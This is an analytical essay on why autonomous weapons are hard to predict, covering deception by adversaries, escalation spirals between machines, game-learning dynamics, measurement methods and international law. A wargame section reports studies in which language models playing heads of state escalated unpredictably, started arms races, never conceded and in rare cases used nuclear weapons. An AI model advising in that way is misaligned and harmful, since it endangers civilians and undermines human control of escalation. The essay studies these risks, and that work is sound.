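A commander can limit the harm a group might do without being able to predict how it will coordinate. For example, a central counter could stop more than ten of 100 drones from attacking, but drones that lost contact could not check it. Engineers could instead arm only ten drones before launch, each with a single warhead, so that the limit would hold whatever the swarm did. Arming so few would also make the swarm less effective. If a target came within reach of five drones picked at random, there would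 be only a 42 per cent chance that at least one of them was armed.

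## Encounters with adversary systems

An army can test how its own drones interact, though not in every combination, but it can't run such tests with the enemy's drones. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that nobody can test encounters between hostile swarms beforehand or foresee all their possible outcomes. Paul Scharre, who wrote the CNAS study of accidents, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even if an army's systems work very well in testing, it doesn't know what the enemy will do or how the two sides' systems will interact.

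An enemy also differs from a complex environment, such as fog, because it acts on purpose and will repeatedly exploit a weakness it discovers. It can choose the situation the weapon faces. Suppose a recogniser fails on one paint pattern in 1,000. If trucks had random patterns, it would miss one truck in 1,000. But an enemy who finds such a pattern can put it on every truck, and the recogniser will then miss them all. The failure rate measured in testing was correct for random patterns, but it no longer helps predict how the recogniser will perform in the next attack.

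### Decoys, camouflage, jamming and altered images

A decoy makes a weapon's sensors register a target where there is none. If an enemy has 10 missile launchers and 40 decoys that a weapon can't tell apart, each attack has a 20 per cent chance of hitting a real launcher. A user who knew about the 40 decoys could forecast this, but one who thought there were only 10 decoys would expect a 50 per cent chance. The enemy also has some control over where the weapon explodes, because it decides where to put the decoys, and a decoy next to a row of houses endangers the people in them.

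Software may make decoys harder to recognize. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, a team at the US think tank RAND forecasts "fog of war machines", AI systems that would hide forces by directing swarms of autonomous decoys.

Camouflage makes a weapon miss real targets, which can endanger the army that relies on it. It can also endanger other people if developers respond by making the recogniser less strict. In the earlier example of an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 others, camouflage might halve the recogniser's chance of accepting an armoured vehicle.

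| | Armoured vehicles accepted | Other vehicles accepted | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the camouflage | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| With the camouflage | 4.5 on average | 2 | 69% |
| After developers loosen the recogniser | 9 | 10 | 47% |

In the last row, the weapon finds as many armoured vehicles as it did at the start, but more than half of its matches are now wrong. The enemy's camouflage has put civilian drivers in more danger, even though their own cars have not changed.

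Jamming can change what a weapon does even if it doesn't affect target recognition, because a weapon that loses contact must stop, return or carry on alone, depending on its rules. It may also miss an order to call off the attack. The user therefore has to predict how the weapon will behave both with and without a link, and the enemy decides when the link fails.

An enemy can also alter what a camera records so that a recogniser gives the wrong label. Small deliberate changes can have far more effect than accidental ones of the same size. A very simple recogniser might add up evidence from 10,000 pixels, each counting equally for or against "tank". If dust makes each pixel one shade lighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 100, the square root of 10,000. If someone who knows how the recogniser works chooses the direction of every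 change, the total moves by 10,000, though a person might not notice either change.

That calculation assumes the enemy knows more than it usually does. Someone painting a truck can't control single pixels, seldom has a copy of the recogniser, and doesn't know the angle or light in which a drone will approach, so deception in the field is cruder. The striped trucks and camouflaged vehicles in Ukraine, described earlier, are good evidence that armies adapt to recognisers. But the accounts of them don't compare hit rates for painted and unpainted trucks, so they don't show how much the paint helps.

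Armies can prepare by hiring people to play the enemy and attack the recogniser in trials. This finds some weaknesses, but it doesn't establish how often the recogniser will fail in war, because the real enemy may try something the testers didn't.

### When two systems answer each other

If both sides have autonomous systems, each system's actions are inputs to the other. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which results from events nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without intending to escalate but the other sees the act as an escalation. Two automated systems could cause inadvertent escalation even if both work exactly as designed.

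Suppose each side programs its system to answer any hostile act with 1.2 times the force it received, on the theory that a firm reply deters. On an invented scale, 1 is a drone flying too close to a ship and 100 is a missile attack on a whole fleet. After n replies the force of the latest act is:

Force = 1.2ⁿ

| Replies so far | Force of the latest act | Time at half a second per reply | Time at ten minutes per reply |
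|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 6.2 | 5 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 20 | 38 | 10 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 25 | 95 | 12.5 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |

No reply is much stronger than the one before it, yet 25 replies escalate a near miss to almost the worst event on the scale. People following the same rule would reach the same level, but they would have four hours to change their minds.

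A false alarm can start the fighting. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, each with a split second to react before it might be destroyed. Software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a malfunction for an attack. The fighting can also escalate when neither side is aggressive. If both systems reply with exactly the force they detect, but their sensors overestimate it by 10 per cent, the force grows nearly sevenfold in 20 replies.

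Simple arithmetic would be enough to forecast this exchange if both multipliers were known, but each side knows only its own. If one side has a multiplier of 1.2, the exchange dies down when the enemy's multiplier is below about 0.83 and grows when it is above that. After ten replies from each side, the force is 0.17 if the enemy's multiplier is 0.7, and 179 if it is 1.4. A side can't narrow that range by testing its own system more thoroughly.

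### The flash crash, and why war has no circuit breaker

Runaway exchanges between programs have already happened in commerce. Altmann and Sauer describe two booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed on Amazon for $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book by the time one seller stepped in.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was more serious. Share indices and the shares of important companies collapsed on the New York Stock Exchange, and high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell far faster than people can, played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too violently, stopped the slide from spreading further, and authorities have since improved them. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that smaller crashes and interventions still occurred daily, and that people disagreed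 about whether the safeguards could prevent another large crash.

The crash is good evidence that programs can together produce an outcome none of their owners wanted, but weaker evidence about how a war would go. A circuit breaker works because an exchange has authority over every trader on it and can stop them all at once. Two armies have no such authority above them, and as Scharre says, war has no way to call a timeout. A fall in share prices can also be reversed, unlike the sinking of a ship. On the other hand, missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of them, so physical weapons can't interact thousands of times a second as trading programs can.

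One side can still build its own circuit breaker. In the example above, if one system never replies with a force greater than 5, the other never replies with more than 6, and the exchange levels off. But the side that stops first may lose ships it could have saved by firing. In a market, the pause applies to everyone, so no trader gains by ignoring it.

During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one caused by sunlight reflected off clouds. People had time to check them because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Scharre describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new, thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and learned that radar stations had detected nothing. He put the chance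 of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. His decision relied partly on knowledge that was not in the warning system. A program could include a rule to check with the radars, but only if its designers had thought of it.

CNAS (2021) warns that if combat moves too fast for people to keep up, they could lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war. Altmann and Sauer limit their version of the argument to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. An exchange between machines can't start if only one side has them.

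### When each side tries to predict the other

Perhaps an army could escape this problem by studying the enemy's past behaviour and predicting its next move. The trouble is that the enemy is doing the same. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, examined this with rock-paper-scissors. Two simulated players repeat the game, and each gradually changes how often it plays each move:

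rate of change of a move's frequency = its frequency × (the move's score − the player's average score)

In rock-paper-scissors, if one player often plays rock, the other does better by playing paper, which then makes scissors a better move for the first. At the game's Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move at random a third of the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy. The learners in this model never settle at that equilibrium, and their strategies keep moving around it as each adapts to the other.

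When a tie was worth nothing to either player, the players' strategies changed in a regular pattern. Sato and colleagues then made each tie a small win for one player and an equal loss for the other. Some starting points still led to regular motion, but others led to chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. At the fastest growth rate they measured, a forecast that started with an error of one part in a million would become useless after about 224 units of the model's time. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would add only about 112 units. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell beforehand which kind a given starting point would produce.

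The players' average scores were nevertheless the same as at the equilibrium. A forecaster could therefore predict the result of a long contest but not the next move, much as a commander may be able to forecast the harm from a campaign but not from one attack. Chaos can also worsen the players' average results, as in the different model described in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*. People don't reliably settle into an equilibrium either. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles among human players in a laboratory.

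Sato and colleagues also point out that a player whose learning follows a regular pattern is easy to exploit, because even a crude opponent can extrapolate the pattern. They conjecture that sophisticated learners will end up choosing either randomly or chaotically, so nobody can forecast their next move. A weapon's user wants to know what it will do next, but if its behaviour is simple enough for the user to foresee, the enemy may also foresee it and evade the weapon.

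More players make matters worse. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with randomly generated payoffs in which players learn from past results. Whether the players settled depended on how much they competed, how quickly they forgot old results and how many of them there were. Players who forgot quickly tended to settle, and competitors with long memories often did not. For competitive games, Sanders and colleagues estimated the size of the range of conditions in which learning fails to settle, for a large number of players p, as:

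size ≈ √(e × (p − 1))

Here e is about 2.718. Going from 26 players to 101 doubles the range. The formula assumes that each player has an unlimited number of actions. Limited computing power restricted the simulations of five-player games to four actions per player, and these simulations matched the theory less closely.

Both models better fit a long contest in which one army changes its camouflage, the other retrains its recognition software, and both remember what worked. They do not describe a single battle with a weapon whose software is fixed, because that weapon learns nothing. Real payoffs are not random, however, and one army may be richer or faster. The models show that behaviour can fail to stabilise when both sides learn, but they do not show how often this happens in war.

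In *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, Rupprecht and Vural (2016) tested what happens when the competitors look ahead instead of learning from the past. They simulated 5,000 agents moving around a square and consuming a resource that spreads like a gas. Simple agents moved in the direction in which the resource increased most steeply. Predictors worked out what would happen if every agent did that, then chose better paths. They then worked out what would happen if the other predictors also chose better paths, and so on.

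If all 5,000 agents were predictors, these calculations never settled exactly. The further ahead the agents looked, the worse their predictions became and the less they consumed. In mixed groups, predictors did better than simple agents as long as there were few predictors. They lost this advantage at about 1,850 predictors with a short horizon, and at about 1,650 with a horizon roughly three times as long. Many of the predictors had been switching back and forth between the same rich spots at the same time.

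These agents knew far more than an army would, including where every agent was and which of the others were predictors. They still failed, because each prediction changed what the others would do. But the agents compete for food and can't shoot or hide, so the crossover points don't show how many predictive drones an army should buy.

### Evidence from wargames

Nobody can rehearse with the real enemy, so researchers use wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) includes a game about a future conflict in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

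The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, recounts the moves. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When that failed, China began submarine operations against shipping and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China fired missiles at both countries' fleets.

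In this account, misunderstanding seems to matter more than speed. The American players could not tell what the blockade was for, and China's players may have thought sinking an empty ship was a minor step. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. This judgment is plausible, but it comes largely from one game, in which people had to imagine how the machines would behave.

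Language models made it possible to run many war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight simulated nations under the control of copies of one model. Over 14 turns of one simulated day each, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three opening scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and no conflict. All five models escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

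Those models date from 2023, but newer ones raise the same concern. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention it was free to ignore. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance, and no model ever made concessions or withdrew. The models also performed so differently with and without a deadline that watching one kind of game would have been a poor guide to the other. Claude won all its games against other models without a deadline but only 33 per cent with one, while GPT-5.2 went from none to 75 per cent.

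In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of long games. They used 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On about a third, at least two of the five differed from the most common answer. So even an army with a stolen copy of the enemy's model could not rely on a trial run to predict the advice the enemy would get.

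There are strong objections to treating any of this as a forecast. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that wargames usually involve few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they give players a bias towards action that real leaders do not have. Even a unanimous result can mislead when there are few runs. If each game had a one in ten chance of ending in a withdrawal, there would still be an 11 per cent chance of seeing none in 21 games. Jensen and colleagues solve the problem of small numbers but offer only fixed options, and Rivera and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they wrote the prompts.

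These language models played heads of state or advised them. Autonomous weapons such as ships' guns and loitering munitions don't conduct diplomacy or decide whether to invade, and most don't run on language models. The results therefore apply most directly to systems that might decide when to activate weapons, and only indirectly to how the weapons would react to one another.

### Whether machine restraint could steady a crisis

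Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines would make a crisis calmer, because a machine feels no fear and has no instinct to save itself, so it can wait before it returns fire. An army that loses a drone also has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a crew.

One wargame supports this view. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a human team and an AI each played the US National Security Council. The human team repeatedly escalated and signalled that it was willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit any confrontation. But *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in another fictional US–China crisis, and according to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The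 two results differ too much to support a general claim that machines are calmer or more violent than people, and a machine's behaviour depends on the model, the instructions and the scenario.

Engineers can make restraint more dependable by writing it as a rule. In the earlier example, a system that always replies at 0.7 calms an exchange with an enemy that replies at 1.2, and it does so at machine speed without anyone intervening. The army that owns it must accept some losses without full retaliation, and it risks a harder attack from an enemy who discovers the rule and knows the reply will be weak. The enemy may also attack machines more readily because nobody is aboard, as happened in RAND's game.

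To reassure an enemy, the rule also has to be believable. An army could announce that its weapons never reply with greater force than they receive, but the enemy would have to trust the announcement. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let others inspect its weapons' software, and point out that the owner could change the software back within minutes of an inspection.

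## How the factors combine and whether predictability can be measured

How much each of the six factors affects a weapon's predictability depends on the others. Adding up a score for each factor would therefore give a misleading measure of the weapon's overall predictability.

Surroundings and mission length are a clear example. Suppose the chance of an important change in the target area is 1 per cent per hour at sea and 10 per cent per hour in a town (both figures are invented). The table gives the chance of at least one such change during a mission.

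| | Ten minutes | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.2% | 10% |
| Town | 1.7% | 65% |

Moving a ten-minute mission from the sea to the town adds about 1.5 percentage points, and lengthening the mission at sea to ten hours adds a little over 9. The figure for a ten-hour mission in the town is 65 per cent, whereas adding the two effects would give only about 11. The table also shows that one favourable factor can make up for a bad one, since being in a town matters little if the mission lasts only ten minutes.

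Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that users find it harder to anticipate a system's actions as both the system and its environment become more complex. They add that safeguards can have side effects. Backup components, for example, may make the whole system more complicated or lead operators to watch it less carefully.

Some interactions involve facts that look harmless on their own. In the Future of Life Institute's fictional scenario, a weapon mistakes a family's house for a sniper's nest. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that a sniper had little use for the house, because sunlight reflected off a nearby glass building made it hard to see that side of the street at the hours when patrols usually passed. To reach the same conclusion, a weapon would need to combine the time of day, the nearby building and the patrols'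 habits.

### Four weapons compared

The table compares four weapons on all six factors. It assumes that the loitering munition is in autonomous mode and that the swarm attacks without human approval.

| Factor | Ship's missile defence at sea | Anti-radar loitering munition | Drone with AI terminal guidance near a front line | Swarm searching a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Written rules | Written rules | Trained tracking software | Trained recognisers and rules for coordination |
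| Task | Shoot down fast objects heading for the ship | Find and hit any radar of a given type | Stay on the vehicle that a pilot marked | Find fighters and decide which drone attacks whom |
| Environment | Open, with few civilians | Wide area that the user can't fully check | Smoke, trees, wrecks and similar vehicles | Crowded, fast-changing and mostly out of view |
| Learning during use | None | None | None in flight, but developers retrain the model | None, unless the designers allow it |
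| Scale and length | A few guns, on for minutes or hours | Hours of searching | Seconds per attack, over many flights | Many copies, for hours |
| Other systems | Friendly ships and aircraft, enemy decoys | Radars that switch off, decoy transmitters | Jamming and camouflage | One another, plus jamming and decoys |
| Dominant factor | Other systems | Length and area of the search | Environment | Task |

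The last row is a judgement. One can reach it by imagining each factor in turn improved as far as possible and asking which improvement would help the user's forecast most.

For the ship, it would help most to know that no friendly ships or aircraft were in range. Little else at sea moves like a missile, and the gun that hit the Missouri in 1991 was firing at chaff that a friendly ship had launched. For the loitering munition, it would help most to shorten the search to a few minutes around a radar whose surroundings the user had just checked.

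For the drone, whose pilot has already chosen the target, a clear view with no smoke or similar vehicles nearby would help predictability most. Enemy camouflage also makes tracking harder. If a single setting is changed so that the software may choose a new target after losing the old one, the type of system probably becomes the most important factor instead.

Perfect coordination would make it easier to foresee where each drone in the swarm goes, but would not help the drones tell fighters from civilians. In the earlier example of a town with 20 fighters and 5,000 civilians, a recogniser with a 1 per cent error rate mistook about 50 civilians for fighters. If the swarm were looking only for armoured vehicles, the interactions between the drones might well be the main source of unpredictability instead.

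### Whether adaptation makes a weapon harder to foresee

A weapon that adapts to its surroundings may reach its goal more often, but its user will find it harder to foresee each step. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) address this problem by asking what kind of trust a soldier can have in an autonomous weapon. One kind depends only on predictability or reliability, so it can apply to any tool.

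In their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call this "thin" trust and contrast it with the "thick" trust that soldiers need in one another. A soldier with thin trust in a rifle knows what it will do in familiar conditions. Thick trust in a comrade also includes knowing why he acts, which lets the soldier guess what he will do in conditions that no training covered. Roff and Danks are discussing weapons that respond to changes in context and make plans, most of which probably don't exist yet. Such a weapon may do something new even in familiar conditions, which undermines thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers have little basis for thick trust. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least in the near future, more autonomy means less trust.

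The loitering munition illustrates the trade-off. Suppose its search area contains three enemy radars, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of staying on long enough for the munition to hit it. A munition that may attack only the first radar has a 50 per cent chance of hitting it. A munition that can move on to the second and then the third has an 87.5 per cent chance of hitting one of the three. But on 37.5 per cent of flights it will hit a radar other than the first, and the user may not have checked who lives near that radar.

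The drone with terminal guidance is an exception to this pattern. Its software continually adjusts the steering in ways nobody could list beforehand, but the adjustments make the drone more likely to hit the vehicle the pilot chose. The ship's gun is similar, because it corrects its aim without changing its rule about what to shoot at. The trade-off is severe for the swarm. Drones that take over from lost members will search more of the town, but they may also attack in streets the commander expected them to avoid.

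Adaptation therefore reduces predictability most when it changes what the weapon attacks or who is nearby, and much less when it changes only how the weapon steers. Roff and Danks suggest that armies could train specialist handlers as they do for animals, have the weapon train with the whole unit, or change how they develop and buy such weapons so that everyone involved understands them. Training with the unit should help where the war resembles the training, but a handler who knows a swarm's habits well may still not know the town where it is used.

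### What the ALFUS scales measure

Engineers have tried to rate autonomous machines on common scales. The best-known attempt is ALFUS, which stands for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. Cunnington, White and de Mel (2019), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models*, set out a version that rates a machine from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

- Mission complexity runs from simple yes-or-no tasks to missions in which a team of machines plans together in real time.
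- Environmental complexity runs from static, simple surroundings to dynamic, hostile ones in which few of the possible courses of action would work.
- Human interaction measures how little help the machine needs. At low levels a person makes the decisions and is busy with the machine for 66 to 95 per cent of the time. At high levels a person sets only strategic goals and is busy with it for 6 to 35 per cent of the time.

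The three ratings add up to a level from 0 (remote control) to 9. The framework reserves level 10 for an ideal machine that needs almost no human help.

These scales are useful for describing what a machine can do, but they don't measure how well people can predict what it will do. They overlap with only some of the six factors. A munition gets the same level whether it carries fuel for one hour or nine, and whether its army launches one or a thousand. They also don't distinguish a system that follows written rules from one that uses a trained model, or a frozen model from one that updates itself. They include no error rates and no count of the people near the target.

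Adding the ratings hides even differences that the scales do measure. Ten different combinations add up to level 6. A machine that carries out a very complex mission in simple surroundings with little help (3, 0 and 3) gets the same total as one that does a very simple task in extremely difficult surroundings with little help (0, 3 and 3). A commander would need quite different information to predict how each would behave.

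### Scoring forecasts instead of weapons

A more direct method is to ask people to forecast what the weapon will do, run a trial, and compare the forecasts with the result. A common measure for this is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of trials. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

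Suppose two people forecast whether a drone will stay on its marked target in five trials. One knows only that it succeeded in 60 per cent of earlier trials. The other also knows how it performed in clear weather and in fog.

| Trial | Weather | Forecast from the average | Forecast from the weather | Did it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | Clear | 60% | 90% | Yes |
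| 3 | Clear | 60% | 90% | No |
| 4 | Fog | 60% | 30% | No |
| 5 | Fog | 60% | 30% | No |

The person who knows only the average has squared errors of 0.16 twice and 0.36 three times, which gives a score of 0.28. The person who knows about the weather has squared errors of 0.01 twice, 0.81 once and 0.09 twice, which gives about 0.20. Knowing about the weather helped, although the confident mistake in the third trial accounts for four-fifths of that person's score. Five trials are far too few to settle which forecaster is better.

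If the true chance of an event is p and someone forecasts a, the average score over many trials will be:

(a − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is zero when the forecaster gives the true chance, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. The second part is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster knows the true chance. Testers could separately score forecasts of the drone's success, route and effects, to match Holland Michel's three kinds of predictability.

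The Brier score is much less useful for rare disasters. If a weapon harms a civilian in one out of 1,000 trials, someone who always forecasts "never" will score 0.001 on average, which looks almost perfect. Someone who always forecasts the true chance will score only 0.000001 better. Testers could instead use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens.

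### Forecasting an AI model's success on single tasks

The Predictable AI research programme has developed such methods mainly for language models. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. But a model that always fails is easy to predict, so a measure that rewarded only accurate forecasts would give it the top score.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by scoring each model together with an assessor, a second program that estimates the model's chance of success on a question before the model answers. The user sets a tolerable error rate, such as 5, 10 or 20 per cent. The assessor then rejects the questions with the lowest estimated chance of success until the error rate on the rest is within that limit. The pair's score is the share of questions that remain.

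In one illustration, a system answers 66 per cent of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. Another system answers only 50 per cent correctly, but its assessor has a better (lower) score of 0.029. The less accurate system is the better choice because its user knows which questions to give it. Similarly, a drone that failed every night and succeeded every day would be easier to use safely than one that failed less often but at random, if its user flew it only by day.

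An assessor also has to work on new tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each one demands. They used the questions to measure 15 language models on the same scales. If a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, one can predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. Assessors that used the ratings made better predictions than those that used the text of the questions instead, and the advantage was clearest on new tasks and benchmarks.

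*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that asking models to rate their own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable way to predict success. Models that did well on some questions about a dataset often did not do well on a new question about the same data. Their probabilities for individual cases were poorly calibrated, but their predictions were more accurate when the probabilities were more extreme. A user could therefore improve accuracy by ignoring predictions with middling probabilities.

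None of these studies tested a weapon. An assessor can process a question before a language model answers it, but a commander who launches a loitering munition doesn't yet know what its sensors will detect, so even a perfect assessor would supply only the middle term in the chain of chances. An onboard assessor that could block an attack at the last moment might prevent many errors, but the user would then also have to forecast when it would do so.

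### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon passes every one of n trials. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent, because a weapon that fails once in 100 uses would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. An army relying on those trials could not rule out 100 failures in 10,000 attacks. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million.

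One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and testers would need about 474 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent. If engineers correct the fault, they have changed the weapon, so strictly the count should start again from zero.

All of this applies only if the trials are representative, meaning the testers drew them at random from the situations the weapon will meet in use. Suppose testers run 300 trials in dry weather, where the weapon never fails, but 5 per cent of its missions take place in fog, where it fails 40 per cent of the time. Its true failure rate is 2 per cent, twice the supposed upper bound, and another 10,000 trials in dry weather would not reveal it.

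Trials cannot cover every combination of conditions. To create data for evaluating software that helps allied forces' systems adapt to new situations, Cunnington and colleagues used six weather conditions with five values each, which makes 15,625 combinations. Adding four kinds of terrain and two kinds of mission brings the total to 125,000, of which 300 trials could cover at most 0.24 per cent. Low coverage alone would not invalidate the bound, because a small random sample can still be fair, as when pollsters question 1,000 voters out of millions. But pollsters draw their sample from a list of voters, and no such list exists for the situations in the next war, which the enemy can also change after seeing how the weapon behaves.

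Engineers try to specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest adding a safety margin around the expected conditions, but say that checking whether such a domain is right remains "an open research question". They also say testers should examine properties other than accuracy, such as whether a small change in the input greatly changes the output, or whether performance collapses just outside the domain. Testers have to look for such weaknesses deliberately, for example by moving a vehicle a few metres and repeating the trial.

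### Whether one threshold could fit every weapon

These difficulties are part of why Holland Michel has doubts about a universal standard. He and his co-authors write that predictability is not a "static or universally measurable" quality, because it depends on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. Spazian and colleagues also consider developing metrics and standards an unsolved technical problem, and think existing test methods need a significant overhaul. In his 2020 study, Holland Michel therefore asks what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use", and how anyone could assure it.

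People who work on testing and measurement have not generally answered him directly, but their methods suggest several replies. Zhou and colleagues claim that their scales are general and do not depend on which systems the testers compare. This shows that some common measurement is possible, at least for written questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues let each user choose a tolerable error rate, so users can share a method without agreeing on a threshold. Engineers can also supplement trials with verification, which *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) describes as producing a compelling argument that a system will not misbehave in a very broad range of circumstances. Such an argument can cover untested situations, but it is only as good as its assumptions about the world.

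Holland Michel seems right that no single number would work, because an error rate that is tolerable in one place could be disastrous in another. Suppose a standard allowed a weapon to mistake 1 per cent of harmless objects for targets. A ship's gun with ten harmless objects in range would make 0.1 such mistakes on average, while a swarm that observed 5,000 civilians would make about 50.

A common procedure for measuring predictability is more realistic than a common number. Before a trial or mission, the people responsible would write down the events they were forecasting, the area and period covered, and the probability of each event. Someone independent would keep the forecasts and score them afterwards. Over time, the scores would show how well a given unit can forecast a given weapon's behaviour in given surroundings. Reviewers would also have to record every event that no one had thought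 to forecast, because a Brier score covers only forecast events.

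## Whether the law should require predictability

Diplomats have argued for years about whether a treaty should require autonomous weapons to be predictable, although nobody has agreed on how to measure it. The usual case for such a rule has three premises:

- An attack is lawful only if the attacker can anticipate its effects and limit them.
- Some combinations of weapon, task, surroundings and mission make this impossible.
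- Nobody may use a weapon in circumstances where they can't use it lawfully.

If all three are true, some uses of autonomous weapons are already illegal, with or without a new treaty.

### What an attacker has to foresee

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attacker who has no idea what a weapon will do can't say how much civilian harm to expect. The treaty also counts an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires.

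At UN talks in September 2026, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security called predictability "an implicit operational necessity" rather than a separate legal requirement, because taking precautions and judging proportionality both presume that someone can foresee an attack's effects. This account comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session.

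Some states are wary of making predictability a legal requirement. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said in the last day's formal session that the text under discussion created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. But even states outside the protocol, such as the United States, accept that attacks must be proportionate, and nobody can judge proportionality without some forecast of the harm.

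The first premise does not require certainty. An attacker who reasonably expected two civilian deaths and caused four has not necessarily broken the law, but one who had no basis for any estimate could not have made the judgement the law requires.

Anticipating a weapon's effects is also different from limiting them. The UN talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's December 2025 working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". Someone who lays mines around a village can anticipate that they will kill civilians but can't limit whom they kill. Someone who releases a weapon over an uninhabited island, with a lock that disarms it at the shoreline, has limited its effects without knowing exactly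 what it will hit.

### Soldiers and older weapons are unpredictable too

After the review conference of November 2026, the ICRC called autonomous weapons unpredictable, and AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) contrasted them with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory. Critics of a predictability rule can reply that this comparison overstates how predictable ordinary warfare is. Unguided shells scatter and frightened soldiers shoot at the wrong people, yet armies use both lawfully.

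Shells, however, scatter around a point that someone has chosen. If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, and the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, only about one shell in 65,000 will land more than 200 metres away. A gunner who checks the area within 200 metres of the aim point has therefore checked nearly everywhere the shell might land. The user of a weapon that searches a circle 20 kilometres in radius would have to check an area 10,000 times as large.

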